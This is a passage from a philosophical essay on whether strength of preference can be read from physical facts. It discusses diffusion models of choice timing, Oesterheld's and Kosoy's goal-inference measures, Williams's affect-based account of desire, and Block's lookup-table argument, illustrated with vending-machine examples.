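The diffusion model is best supported in perception, where an experimenter can set the strength of the evidence. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005) describe how a stronger stimulus makes judgements faster and more accurate, and they account for both effects with a single diffusion model. Choices between things that people value lack this outside check, since an experimenter cannot set how much a subject likes tea. Milosavljevic, Malmaud and colleagues (2010), in *The Drift Diffusion Model can account for the accuracy and reaction time*, nonetheless found that the model fits such choices under both high and low time pressure.

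*Learning to Choose* (2024) fitted the model to rats that were learning which stimulus led to a better reward, a 16 per cent sugar solution. The drift had a correlation of 0.92 with how often the rats chose the better stimulus. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because the fitting procedure estimates the drift from the rats' choices. The more informative result is that the bound showed no clear relationship with how often they chose well. This suggests that the rats didn't become more consistent by deliberating for longer.

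*Humans can infer social preferences from decision speed alone* (2024) avoids the circularity by estimating preferences without using the choices. Its subjects decided how many points to keep for themselves by choosing between two offers at a time. The researchers assumed that each person had an ideal number of points, that an offer lost value with the square of its distance from that ideal, and that the drift was a linear function of the difference in value. Two offers equally far from the ideal, one on each side, then have the same value and should take longest to choose between. The researchers could therefore estimate the ideal from response times alone.

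However, the simple version of the model predicts that errors take as long on average as correct choices if the total starts midway between the bounds, and in real data they often don't. *Different Forms of Variability Could Explain a Difference Between Human and Rat Decision Making* finds the basic model incompatible with data from both species. Modellers usually fix this by letting the drift or the starting point vary from one trial to the next. If the drift varies, a chooser has a range of drifts for each pair of options, and the nearest thing to a single strength of preference is the average drift.

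### Recovering the gaps between three drinks

The model can sometimes distinguish machines that the lookup table made identical. For example, one of the earlier evaluators stores cocoa at 0.65, while the other stores it at 0.4225 and takes square roots before averaging lotteries. Both store coffee at 0 and tea at 1. Suppose both machines choose between guaranteed drinks by accumulating evidence, with a drift of twice the difference between the stored numbers and with the noise and the bound each set at 1.

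| Drinks in stock | Stored numbers 0, 0.65, 1 | Stored numbers 0, 0.4225, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| cocoa, tea | tea 80% of the time, 0.86 seconds | tea 91% of the time, 0.71 seconds |
| coffee, cocoa | cocoa 93% of the time, 0.66 seconds | cocoa 84% of the time, 0.81 seconds |
| coffee, tea | tea 98% of the time, 0.48 seconds | tea 98% of the time, 0.48 seconds |

Both machines favour the same drink on every menu, so a chip that listed only favourites would be the same for both. But the machine with cocoa at 0.65 hesitates more between cocoa and tea, while the one with cocoa at 0.4225 hesitates more between coffee and cocoa. The engineer can therefore answer Luce and Raiffa's objection for these two machines without offering them any gambles. (If the second machine also took square roots before accumulating evidence, its timings would match the first machine's, and she would have to decide which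 of two numbers in the circuit was the value.)

An observer can also use the drifts to test the model. For the machine with cocoa at 0.65, the drifts are 0.7 between cocoa and tea, 1.3 between coffee and cocoa, and 2 between coffee and tea. The two smaller drifts add up to the largest, as they must if drift is proportional to a difference in value. If the observer measured three drifts that did not sum in this way, she would have to give up that assumption or suppose that the noise differed between menus.

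Savage's boy wavers over the pony but never between the two bicycles, so the inferred strengths of his preferences would not add up. But bicycles are easier to compare with each other than with a pony, so the noise may be much greater when the pony is one of the options. Even a small difference in value between the bicycles would then settle the choice every time. Timing alone gives only the ratio of drift to noise, so it can't show which of the two has changed. A complete physical description of the machine has a real advantage here, because an engineer can use it to measure the noise for each set of options from inside the machine and find out.

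### Rescaling the evidence and speeding up the clock

The timings do not determine the size of the drift itself. The formulas for *P* and *T* contain the drift, the bound and the noise only in the combinations *av*/*s*² and *a*/*v*. If the engineer multiplies all three by 100, the top and bottom of the first combination both grow by a factor of 10,000, and those of the second by a factor of 100, so neither combination changes. A machine with a drift of 200, a bound of 100 and noise of 100 therefore chooses each option exactly as often, and exactly as fast, as a machine with a drift of 2, a bound of 1 and noise of 1. *Semantic influences on object detection*, a study that applies the model to vision, describes the usual solution, which is to set the noise to 1 and read the drift as a signal-to-noise ratio.

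Looking inside the machine doesn't help with this problem. The engineer can see whether the register holds 2 or 200, but the difference depends on the scale the manufacturer used to store evidence. That scale is arbitrary in the same way as the scale of a utility function.

The ratio *v*/*s* does stay the same after the change. Drift is measured in evidence per second and noise in evidence per square root of a second, so the units of evidence cancel and leave a number per square root of a second. Every laboratory can agree on the length of a second, so this ratio looks like a promising way to compare two machines. On this measure, the strong preference in the earlier table is 2 and the weak one is 0.2.

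But the measure depends on how fast the machine runs. Suppose the engineer runs everything in the machine with the strong preference four times faster. The drift, *v*, rises from 2 to 8. The variance of the noise also rises fourfold, so the noise, *s*, doubles from 1 to 2. The bound, *a*, remains at 1. Since *av*/*s*² is 8/4 = 2, as before, the machine still pours tea 98.2 per cent of the time, and it now takes 0.12 seconds instead of 0.48. Yet *v*/*s* has doubled from 2 to 4. Running any such machine *k* times faster multiplies this ratio by √*k* without changing the machine's choices. Few people would say that running a machine faster doubles the strength of its preference for tea.

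The clock also undermines the earlier contrast between a weak preference with a high bound and a strong preference with a low one. If the machine with a drift of 2 and a bound of 1 runs a hundred times slower, its drift falls to 0.02 and its noise to 0.1. Multiplying the drift, noise and bound by 10, which changes nothing observable, then gives a drift of 0.2, noise of 1 and a bound of 10. These are the values for the machine with the weak preference that took 48 seconds to decide. One observer can describe it as patient and nearly indifferent, another as keen and slow, and the accumulator's behaviour fits both descriptions equally well.

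The engineer could look for a clock inside the machine. If the sensors and pumps run at normal speed and only the deliberation takes 48 seconds, "patient" seems a better description than "slow". Or she could measure time in steps of the program, which makes the ratio of drift to noise independent of clock speed. But the programmer chooses the size of a step. A program that takes steps half as large, twice as often, behaves almost the same way, and its ratio per step is smaller by a factor of √2.

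She could also use *av*/*s*², which has no units and stays the same if she changes the units of time or evidence. However, it is just half the logarithm of the odds of choosing tea, so she could have learned it by counting how often the machine chooses tea. It also rises with the machine's caution as well as with its preference.

Gap ratios are much more stable. If the drift between coffee and cocoa is 1.3 and the drift between cocoa and tea is 0.7, the ratio is about 1.86. Neither multiplying all the evidence by 100 nor running the machine four times faster changes this ratio. If drift is proportional to value, the mechanism can therefore provide the gap ratio within one machine, but not yet a shared unit.

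### Inferring a goal from a physical structure

The drift-diffusion model assumes that the observer knows which options the machine is choosing between. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, asks the more basic question of how to find out, from the physical state of a world alone, which things in it have preferences and what those preferences are. He needs an answer because preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible overall, offers no guidance in a purely physical world until someone has identified the preferences in it.

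Oesterheld's worlds are cellular automata. A cellular automaton consists of cells, each in one of a few possible states, and a rule that determines the next state of the whole collection from the current one. Nothing in such a world is labelled "agent". A vending machine would be a pattern of cells, or a "structure", and a utility function would assign a number to each possible history of the world.

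He treats a utility function *u* as a hypothesis about the structure, and reads the hypothesis as a claim about where the structure came from: that someone who wanted to maximise *u* chose it. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of the hypothesis:

*P*(*u* | structure) = *P*(structure | *u*) × *P*(*u*) / *P*(structure)

*P*(structure | *u*) is the chance that a roughly rational agent with the goal *u* would choose this structure from all the possible ones. It is high if the structure serves *u* well and few other structures do. Almost anything increases entropy, for example, so someone who wanted more entropy would have little reason to choose a vending machine in particular. *P*(*u*) is how plausible the goal is before anyone looks at the structure, and Oesterheld suggests making it higher for goals with shorter descriptions. Dividing by *P*(structure) makes the probabilities of all the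 goals add up to 1.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the goal "customers get tea" takes 10 bits to describe, which gives it a prior probability of 2⁻¹⁰. Suppose also that someone with this goal would choose our vending machine with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, because many other machines would do just as well. The product is 2⁻²⁰. Someone with the goal "this exact arrangement of cells exists" would choose the machine for certain, but that goal takes 60 bits to describe, so the product is 2⁻⁶⁰. The tea goal is therefore about a trillion times more probable.

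The formalism uses the whole physical structure as data but gives no special role to a value variable. If an evaluator and the lookup table compiled from it serve customers equally well, someone who wanted to serve tea would have no reason to choose one over the other. A jammed evaluator that always pours coffee serves a tea-lover badly, so the tea goal becomes less probable even though the register still ranks tea highest. Lewis's treatment of the defective calculator suggests the opposite conclusion, because it interprets a state by what that state does in machines of the same model.

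Oesterheld notes that the utility functions *u* and 2*u* represent the same preferences, but that 2*u* counts for more when one adds up the utilities of different individuals. He says that his approach makes this problem of scale explicit but does not solve it, and he sets it aside.

Bayes' rule can't determine how strong a preference is either. Someone who wanted to maximise 2*u* would choose the same structures as someone who wanted to maximise *u*, so the structure is equally probable on both hypotheses. Only the prior can separate them, and a prior that favours short descriptions will favour *u* because writing "2" takes a few extra symbols. It would be strange to let notation decide how much a preference counts.

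A footnote in the paper suggests restricting utilities to the interval from 0 to 1, which avoids infinite values and allows utilities to be normalised. This restriction doesn't pick out one scale, because if *u* fits in the interval, so does half of *u*. Fixing the scale requires another rule, such as that every utility function assigns 0 to its worst outcome and 1 to its best. The strongest possible preference would then be equally strong under every utility function by stipulation.

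The probabilities measure how clearly a structure looks designed to pursue a goal, which can differ from how strongly it prefers that goal. Oesterheld describes *P*(*u* | structure) as the degree to which *u* is important to the structure, and he defines a structure's welfare as the average of all possible utility functions, weighted by their probabilities. He expects most of the probability for a meaningless structure to fall on constant functions, which give every outcome the same value. Suppose that one machine has a probability of 0.99 for a tea goal that runs from 0 to 1, and another has a probability of 0.1 for the same goal, with the rest on constant functions. Getting tea then adds 0.99 to the first machine's welfare and only 0.1 to the second's. A simple device that only pours tea might have a higher probability for the tea goal than a person who loves tea, because people do so many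 other things.

Nobody can carry out the full calculation, because it sums over all possible utility functions and the suggested prior is uncomputable. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a related, more practical measure of how well the goal of maximising a given utility function predicts a system's decisions. Its algorithms run on small decision problems with finitely many states.

### Kosoy's measure of agency

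Vanessa Kosoy works on a mathematical theory of agents, partly so that an AI could work out what its user wants. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), she proposes a way to infer a utility function from a policy. The main obstacle is that any policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that rewards doing exactly what the policy does. Like Oesterheld, she uses description length to rule out such contrived utility functions.

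If we take the agent's prior beliefs about its environment as known, her measure scores a policy by looking for the utility function *U* that maximises

(length of the shortest program that does at least as well on *U*) − (length of the shortest description of *U*)

For a chess program, again with invented numbers, the goal "win at chess" might take 200 bits to describe, and the shortest program that plays as well might take 10,000, which gives the goal a score of 9,800. The contrived goal of making exactly this program's moves takes about as many bits to describe as the policy itself, so its score is around zero. The inferred utility function is one with the highest score or close to it. Kosoy does not expect a clear answer for every object, and says that there is no canonical way to assign a utility function to a rock.

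A short program can search through possible actions and choose the one with the highest expected utility. With enough computing time, it may pursue its goal extremely well, but the measure gives it a low score because it is short. When a reader raised this problem, Kosoy replied that she was well aware of it and regarded the present version as a toy model. A more realistic version would take account of how much computation a program needs as well as how long it is.

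Her utility functions run from 0 to 1, but as with Oesterheld's interval, this doesn't fix a unit. She conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two utility functions, the two must be rescalings of each other "locally". Among histories that share a long enough beginning, one function would be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant, but the multiple could differ for histories that begin differently. Even if this were true, it would settle gap ratios only among outcomes on the same branch of history.

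The claim turned out to be false as stated. A reader asked whether one could alter the utilities of situations that the ideal policy never reaches without changing the policy. Kosoy agreed that one could, for example by setting the utility to zero after some action the policy never takes, and she suggested possible repairs. The reader also asked whether a non-linear transformation of the utilities would leave the policy unchanged. She answered that it would not, because it changes the expected utilities. For the same reason, choices among lotteries determine more than a ranking.

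The measure takes only a policy as its input, so it assigns the same utility function to an evaluator and to its lookup table when "policy" means only outward behaviour. Kosoy intends the word to cover more than that, so her measure need not imply that only choices fix preferences. She describes agents that also have an internal interface, through which they can run programs and read the results. She suspects that a version of her measure for such agents would treat some of a person's inner mental life as inputs and outputs of this kind. An evaluator that runs a program to value cocoa would then have a different policy from a table that looks up the answer, even if the two machines always pour the same drink.

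Applying this to a physical object requires knowing which programs it is running. Kosoy and Alexander Appel's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes a mathematical operation that takes a hypothesis about the universe and yields the computations that the universe runs. An agent's preferences are then about which computations run and what they output. The framework allows only preferences under which running more computations never makes things worse. The destruction of the universe is therefore always the worst possible outcome, which gives the scale a fixed bottom. When a reader objected that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than death, Kosoy replied that she did not know how to reconcile this with the framework. A later note in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a solution that seems satisfactory.

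## The view that strength of preference rests on feeling

An accumulator's timings can give gap ratios, but neither they nor Oesterheld's search for the most likely goal provides a natural zero or a shared unit. A third approach is to look for both in affect, which is felt pleasantness or unpleasantness. The philosopher J. R. G. Williams has worked this approach out in detail. His *Affect, Desire and Interpretation* (2023) starts with two friends who plan to exercise together. One would much rather walk and the other would slightly rather run, so other things being equal they should walk. This reasoning compares the strength of one friend's preference with the strength of the other's. Williams thinks people are right to reason this way, and he asks what more basic facts could make such comparisons true.

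### Why choices can't compare Ann with Bob

He begins with a toy theory on which only choices determine desires. An interpretation of a person assigns probabilities to represent their beliefs and utilities to represent their desires. It fits a choice if the chosen option has at least as high an expected utility as every alternative. On this theory, any interpretation that fits all the choices a person is disposed to make is correct.

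Suppose Ann desires walking more than Bob does. Then some correct interpretation of Ann gives walking a higher utility than some correct interpretation of Bob does, say 7 for Ann and 4 for Bob. Adding 5 to all of Bob's utilities raises his utility for walking to 9, which is higher than Ann's. This is a rescaling, so the new interpretation fits Bob's choices as well as the old one did, and a large enough number will reverse the order whatever the original utilities were. The toy theory has no rule for coordinating the two interpretations, so Ann wants to walk more on one correct pairing and Bob does on another. On this theory, there is no fact about which of them wants it more. There is also no fact about whose preference for walking over running is stronger, because multiplying Bob's utilities can make the gap between his utilities for walking and running as large as we like.

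Someone who agreed with Robbins could accept this result as a discovery about desire. Williams takes it as a reason to reject the toy theory, because he assumes from the start that some comparisons are true. He supports the assumption by pointing to everyday trade-offs and to theories of social justice that depend on them. This won't persuade a sceptic who thinks both rest on a mistake. His own theory is best read as an account of how comparisons could be true if any are.

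### Bob and Bob*

Williams uses a test case to check whether a theory that allows comparisons gets them right. At the start of a week, Ann hates walking and hates running only a little less. Her mood darkens until, by Friday, she hates almost everything about as much. Ann* has had a similar life, but she loves walking and loves running even more, and by Friday she loves almost everything. The gaps between their desires now match exactly. Both would rather run than watch television, though running is the least bad option for Ann and the best of several delightful ones for Ann*. An observer could still tell them apart by asking whether they like television more than they used to.

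The case of Bob and Bob* removes this clue. They begin the week in the states that Ann and Ann* reached on Friday, so neither can report a change of mood, and their lives have otherwise been as similar as possible. The table below gives them invented utilities and adds a third man, Carl, who is not in Williams's paper.

| | Work | Television | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| Bob* | 5 | 6 | 8 |
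| Carl | 10 | 12 | 16 |

Bob*'s numbers are Bob's plus 10, and Carl's are twice Bob*'s. All three men choose running when they can and would give up an evening of television for a coin toss between running and work. Their choices place television a third of the way from work to running, but don't show that Bob is miserable or that Carl's preferences are twice as strong as Bob*'s.

One might doubt that Bob and Bob* would choose alike. If both are offered a dreamless sleep with a utility of 0, Bob will sleep and Bob* will go running. To keep their choices the same, we have to suppose that Bob's utility for sleep is also 10 lower than Bob*'s, even though neither will feel anything while asleep. That is possible, since people dread things they won't experience, but it makes Bob stranger than a man who is merely gloomy. Carl's case avoids this problem because doubling a utility of 0 leaves it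 unchanged.

### Reasonable desires

Williams had already added to the toy theory before he turned to affect. In 2020 he defended a version of radical interpretation, the approach Lewis applied to Karl. The correct interpretation of a person makes the best sense of how they are disposed to act, given their evidence. Making sense of someone includes attributing desires to them that are reasonable as well as consistent. It is unreasonable to want a saucer of mud for its own sake. Williams slightly prefers granary bread to white, and it would also be unreasonable for that preference to be as strong as his preference for sitting in a warm room over being tortured to death.

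This standard rules out many rescalings, because they turn sensible desires into exaggerated ones. But it seems to give the wrong answer about Bob and Bob*. They have seen and heard the same things, so they presumably have the same reasons to want things. The most reasonable desires that fit Bob's choices are then also the most reasonable ones that fit Bob*'s, and the theory implies that both want to run equally strongly. Lewis's Principle of Charity had a similar problem with the lookup table, where the strength of the machine's preference for tea seemed to come from the interpreter.

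### Adding affect to the facts

Bob's life has felt bad and Bob*'s has felt good. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Adam Pautz, Williams adds this difference to the facts that an interpretation must make sense of. Those facts now include how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling attached to each of a person's beliefs is.

He treats affect as a distinct kind of experience that other mental states produce. Two people might have the same burning sensation from a chilli, but only one might enjoy it. A belief can also have affect attached to it, as when someone feels bad whenever they think about being a failure. Affect also steers behaviour without deliberation. A writer who has decided to save the rest of a chocolate bar may look up from an essay to find she has eaten another piece.

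To compare different people's feelings, Williams assumes that they all belong to the same space. He takes its two dimensions, pleasantness and arousal, from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Excited anticipation is pleasant with high arousal, and despair is unpleasant with low arousal. If we all share this space, there is a fact about how close one person's enjoyment of a chilli is to another's. Williams compares his assumption to assuming that different people's colour experiences come from the same range.

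Williams still needs a link between feeling and desire. Pautz suggested that enjoying something gives us a reason to desire it. Williams disagrees, because honest criticism of our work can upset us even though we want it, and the right response is to let the frustration go rather than want the criticism less. He proposes instead that people ought to meet this condition: a feeling of a certain sign and strength is attached to their belief that something is so only if they desire that thing, for its own sake, with the same sign and strength.

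Philosophers call such a requirement "wide-scope". Any mismatch between feeling and desire violates it, but it doesn't specify which of the two should change. Someone who enjoys other people's suffering without desiring it violates the requirement, and the right way to meet it is to stop enjoying the suffering.

The phrase "for its own sake" matters because one piece of news can be both bad in itself and a sign of something good. Williams imagines a monarch who loves a general but loves the kingdom more, and knows that the kingdom will survive only if the general dies. The monarch welcomes the news of the death overall, but the belief that the general is dead still makes the monarch sad. An interpreter therefore can't infer the utility of a whole outcome directly from the feeling that one part of it causes.

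We can now distinguish Bob from Bob*. If an interpreter gives Bob* the reasonable desires, they will not match his feelings. Higher desires that match his feelings will still fit his choices, but they will be less reasonable. Williams puts consistency among a person's choices, feelings and desires ahead of reasonableness, so he concludes that Bob* has the higher desires.

Two feelings are enough to fix the zero and unit of a person's desires, and a third tests whether his feelings fit his choices. Suppose an observer of Bob*'s choices assigns 0 to work, 1/3 to television and 1 to running, and suppose Bob* wants each only for its own sake. If work feels like 5 to him and running like 8, multiplying the observer's numbers by 3 and adding 5 gives the strengths of his desires, so television should feel like 6. For Carl, if work feels like 10 and running like 16, television should feel like 12.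 If it felt like 15 instead, no set of desires would match both his choices and his feelings, and Williams would have to count him as somewhat irrational.

The argument for an exact match is less secure. Williams draws on Shelly Kagan's view that well-being consists in enjoying good things, and on the claim that we should desire what is good. But he acknowledges that Kagan thinks enjoying a good thing too much doesn't reduce well-being, so this view doesn't give an exact level of enjoyment to match. He also notes that a different pair of principles would require only that we desire a thing at least as much as we enjoy it. Bob*'s enjoyment would then set a minimum strength for his desires, but not their exact strength.

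### Pruss on the zero point

Some moral theories require a zero point for utility. Pruss (2025), in *Desire, preference, and utilitarianism*, discusses the view that the right action is the one that maximises everyone's total desire satisfaction. On this view, adding a person to the population is good if their overall satisfaction is positive and bad if it is negative. The three numbers in the table add up to −11 for Bob and 19 for Bob*, so it would be good to create Bob* and bad to create Bob. Their preferences can't justify this difference, because adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities changes none of his preferences.

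The zero makes no difference when the same people will exist whatever we do. Adding 10 to Bob's utilities then adds 10 to the total for every available action, so the ranking of actions stays the same. The unit still matters, and Pruss gives a separate example. Two people both prefer a brownie to ice cream, and there is one serving of each. As with the machine that had only tea and coffee, the two people would make the same choices between lotteries, even if one cares a lot and the other hardly at all. But a utilitarian should give the brownie to the person who cares more.

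Pruss infers that desires must include something that preferences lack, which he calls "mental intensity of desire". He doubts that anyone can quantify this intensity, so he considers it a problem for the moral theory. Barrett (2019), in *Interpersonal comparisons with preferences and desires*, also distinguishes preferences from desires, but believes the distinction is the key to making comparisons between people.

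The obvious candidate for zero on a scale of affect is the point at which something feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. One of Williams's puzzle cases seems to count against using it. Sally has built her career around relieving intense suffering, yet she feels no great pleasure when she succeeds, because the people she helps are still suffering to some degree. If her feelings matched her desires, one might expect her to be delighted. Williams replies that she desires neither the intense suffering nor the milder suffering that replaces it. Both are below zero for her, with a large gap between them. She can also take pleasure in having helped, which is separate from how she feels about the suffering that remains.

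### When feelings and choices disagree

In another of Williams's puzzle cases, which is harder to answer, Sally devotes much of her life to campaigning against climate change but gets angrier at someone who pushes in front of her in a queue than at the thought of climate change. Williams attributes part of this difference to arousal, since the queue-jumper is right there and she can do something about it. He accepts that climate change may still not feel many times more unpleasant to her than the queue-jumping, and he counts the remaining mismatch as a kind of irrationality.

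This is plausible about Sally, but it makes her feelings a poor guide to the unit for measuring her preferences. Suppose her sacrifices show that she cares 1,000 times more about preventing climate change than about keeping her place in the queue, while climate change feels only twice as bad to her. If we set the queue-jumping at −1 to match how it feels, climate change comes out at −1,000. If we instead set climate change at −2 to match how it feels, the queue-jumping comes out at −0.002. The two scales differ by a factor of 500, and so will any comparison between Sally and someone else. Williams's preference for reasonable desires might favour one scale, but then reasonableness would mostly determine the unit, and he wanted affect to determine it.

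Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, describes a more extreme mismatch, in an imagined artificial mind where the signal from the emotional centre has its sign reversed on the way to the motivational centre, so that the mind seeks out what makes it suffer. Its choices imply that it wants the suffering, while its feelings imply the opposite. Williams's priority for consistency doesn't resolve this conflict, because any interpretation will contradict either the choices or the feelings. It is also unclear what the mind feels. Williams thinks pleasant feelings serve partly to promote the activities that cause them, and by that test the reversed signal looks like pleasure, however awful the mind's experience may be. Tomasik compares the case to a rigged election and suggests that concern for what the voters felt would favour stopping the suffering.

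Tomasik also questions whether feeling is more basic than preference. People with pain asymbolia feel pain but do not find it unpleasant. He takes this to suggest that a desire for pain to stop, perhaps an implicit one, is an important part of what makes pain bad. He then asks whether pleasure and suffering might themselves be a type of preference. If they are, explaining a preference's strength by feeling only explains it by another preference, whose strength would also need explaining.

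### Whether physical facts determine feelings

If feeling gives preferences their strength, an engineer who knows every physical fact can work out those strengths only if the physical facts determine what a machine feels. Williams takes no position on whether they do. He mentions that affect might be a basic non-physical quality, a state with a certain function, or a command to seek or avoid whatever it is attached to.

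If affect is a state with a certain function, the engineer could identify it from its causes and effects, and Bob and Bob* would have to differ somewhere in their wiring despite choosing alike. But she may run into the rescaling problem again. If she doubles every affect signal in a machine and halves the sensitivity of everything that responds to them, the machine will behave exactly as before. Either the doubled signals feel no stronger, or how strong they feel depends on something besides their effects on the rest of the machine, such as their physical size.

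If affect is instead something beyond the physical facts, two physically identical machines could feel differently, and one could have much stronger preferences than the other. This is the only version of the argument about physical knowledge in which preferences have a definite strength that complete physical knowledge would not reveal. Lewis ruled it out by assuming that physical duplicates have the same desires.

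David Chalmers takes an intermediate position, arguing that feelings are not physical but that laws of nature connect them to physical states. An engineer who knew both those laws and the physics could still calculate what a machine feels.

The economist's traditional objection is that nobody could discover such laws, because pleasures are private. Sevilla (2009), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being, the evaluative attitudes, and type correspondence between mind and brain*, traces this objection to William Stanley Jevons and Robbins. To illustrate it, he admits that he can't tell whether he is happier than a man who has just walked past his table. He agrees that choices can't settle such comparisons, because Mack and Jenny might choose alike in every situation even though Mack is always happier, or his happiness depends much more on getting what he prefers than Jenny's does.

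Sevilla argues that every type of mental event corresponds to a type of brain event, and that any difference in the intensity of a feeling corresponds to some difference in the brain. As an example, he cites a report that certain slow brain waves last longer when people feel more pain. If such correspondences hold for all feelings, we could in principle tell which of two people is happier by examining their brains, though he expects it could take centuries to learn to measure this precisely.

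Sevilla says that his view is incompatible with Chalmers's "zombies", imaginary beings physically identical to people but without experiences. This seems too strong, because Chalmers claims only that zombies are possible in a world with different laws, and Sevilla needs his correspondences to hold only in our world.

Privacy is a bigger problem when we try to establish the correspondences. Sevilla admits that the evidence comes from what people say and do, and he relies on controlled experiments to make it trustworthy. Suppose two patients both rate their pain at 7 out of 10, but the second patient's slow waves last twice as long. She may be in more pain and use the scale differently, or her brain may produce longer waves for the same pain. We can't tell which from their ratings. Human brains are generally similar, which gives us some reason to expect similar waves to go with similar pains,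 and this is probably the best argument for comparing people's feelings.

It helps much less with machines. Sevilla allows that the same type of feeling might have a different physical basis in another species, so a correspondence found in human brains needn't apply to a circuit. He also mentions that recreating one person's brain states in another person's brain might be possible, which would let the second person experience part of the first's mental life directly. But the second person would have to keep some of their own brain states to remain the one having the experience, and those might change how the pleasure felt.

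### A chooser that feels nothing

Suppose that the vending machine with 0.65 in its register for cocoa feels nothing. If strength of preference is strength of feeling, the machine's preference for tea over cocoa has no strength, not even a small one. The number in the register would still guide its choices, but the engineer who found no strength in the circuit would have missed nothing. To be sure of this, though, she would need to know that the machine has no feelings, which raises the problem of other minds again.

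Williams's own rule does not imply that a machine without feelings has no strengths of preference. The rule applies only where a feeling is attached to a belief, so every rescaling of the machine's utilities satisfies it. (If we counted the absence of feeling as a feeling of strength zero, the rule would require the machine to be indifferent to everything, which doesn't fit its choices.) Only reasonableness is left to select among the rescalings. It might do so for a person who had lost all feeling but still had human reasons to want things. But if a vending machine has beliefs and desires at all, it is hard to see what would make one strength of its preference for tea more reasonable than another.

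The machine's preferences might instead have another kind of strength, since its stored number could control effort, hesitation and learning whether or not the machine feels anything. Tomasik describes a similar quantity in brains, where groups of neurons compete like voters in an election. If 55 per cent of the votes are for staying up to answer a comment and 45 per cent are for going to sleep, the preference for staying up is weak. Pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a landslide, and many more neurons vote strongly. Tomasik counts both the margin and the number of voters towards the strength of the preference. An engineer could measure both in a system that felt nothing, but would have to decide what counts as one vote before comparing that system with a different one.

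Tomasik's example of a mind with little emotion is Mr Spock from *Star Trek*, who lacks the bodily arousal and sudden changes of behaviour that accompany human feelings. Spock's calculations still embody preferences about how the world should be. Tomasik leaves open whether bad news spreading through Spock's brain would be unpleasant to some degree. Suppose it would not be, and that Spock would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk to a planet to save a ship. It would be strange to deny that he cares far more about the planet than about the ship. On the usual convention that a gamble's value is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, saving the planet matters to him a thousand times as much as saving the ship, and we can say this without mentioning feelings. We can't yet say whether he cares more about the ship than Bob does about going for a run.

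## Whether a lookup table has preferences at all

So far we have assumed that the chip with thirteen stored rows prefers tea to cocoa, and have asked only how strongly. A critic of the lookup-table argument can reject that assumption. A coin that lands heads doesn't prefer heads, and nobody thinks a complete physical description of the coin leaves out the strength of such a preference. If the chip is like the coin, the engineer should expect to find no strength of preference in it, and she could conclude nothing from this about people, or about machines that really do prefer some things to others.

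### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers have debated a similar case involving intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view refines Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

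Block imagined programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so the list is finite, though enormous. The programmers keep the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly, and record them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the reply. Each time the judge types again, the machine does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. To give the replies a consistent personality, the programmers might answer as Block's Aunt Bertha would.

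This machine could talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of that pun and put it on the tape. Block compared the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once by repeating each one's moves against the other, so his brilliant games are no evidence that he is brilliant himself.

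Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He allows that Martians might think by quite different means from ours and be just as intelligent. He also holds that if engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it showed would be its own rather than its designers'.

### From intelligence to preference

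Although Block's subject was intelligence, he adds in a footnote that his machine has no mental states. It therefore wants nothing, even when it types that it would love a cup of tea. The vending machine's chip works in much the same way with far fewer entries, so anyone who agrees with Block should doubt that the vending machine prefers tea.

It is harder to say what the chip lacks. Block thinks intelligence needs a certain "richness" of processing, but admits he can't say much about what this is. For preference, we can be a little more specific. Nothing in the chip keeps its rows consistent with one another. Suppose the engineer overwrites the row for coffee and tea so that the machine pours coffee. It now chooses tea over cocoa, cocoa over coffee and coffee over tea. Its choices no longer form a ranking, but it runs as smoothly as before.

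She can't produce this circle by changing an evaluator's numbers. If she raises coffee's number above tea's while tea's stays above cocoa's, the machine will also choose coffee over cocoa. The same few numbers explain its choices on every menu, which makes them a good candidate for the machine's preferences, whereas the chip has only separate entries that happen to fit together.

But preference may require much less than intelligence, which Block defines as having thought or reason. People say that a snail prefers lettuce to cabbage without supposing that it reasons. So one can agree with Block that his conversation machine isn't intelligent and still think that a chip can prefer tea.

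### How large the table would have to be

Block's machine could never exist, and some critics think this makes it a poor guide to minds. The chip with thirteen rows would be easy to build, but tables grow quickly as the range of possible inputs widens. For 1,000 options offered two at a time, a table needs 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500 entries, which would fit on any phone. If the machine can face any menu of two or more of those options, the table needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ − 1,001 entries, or about 10³⁰¹.

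Memory has a similar effect. If a machine's choice depends on its last 20 observations, each of 100 possible kinds, its table needs 100²⁰ = 10⁴⁰ entries. A table for conversation needs even more. Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog post *GAZP vs. GLUT* (GLUT stands for "giant lookup table") gives a figure for exchanges of twenty ten-word remarks in Basic English, an 850-word version of English. Block's rough estimate for an hour of ordinary English is higher still.

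| What the table covers | Entries |
|---|---|
| Three drinks, every menu | 4 |
| 1,000 options, two at a time | 499,500 |
| 20 successive observations of 100 kinds | 10⁴⁰ |
| 1,000 options, every menu | about 10³⁰¹ |
| Twenty ten-word remarks in Basic English | 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ |
| An hour of typed conversation | about 10¹⁵⁰⁰ |

At one silicon atom per entry, the table with 10⁴⁰ entries would fill a cube nearly six kilometres across. Doubling the number of observations to 40 would require 10⁸⁰ entries, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

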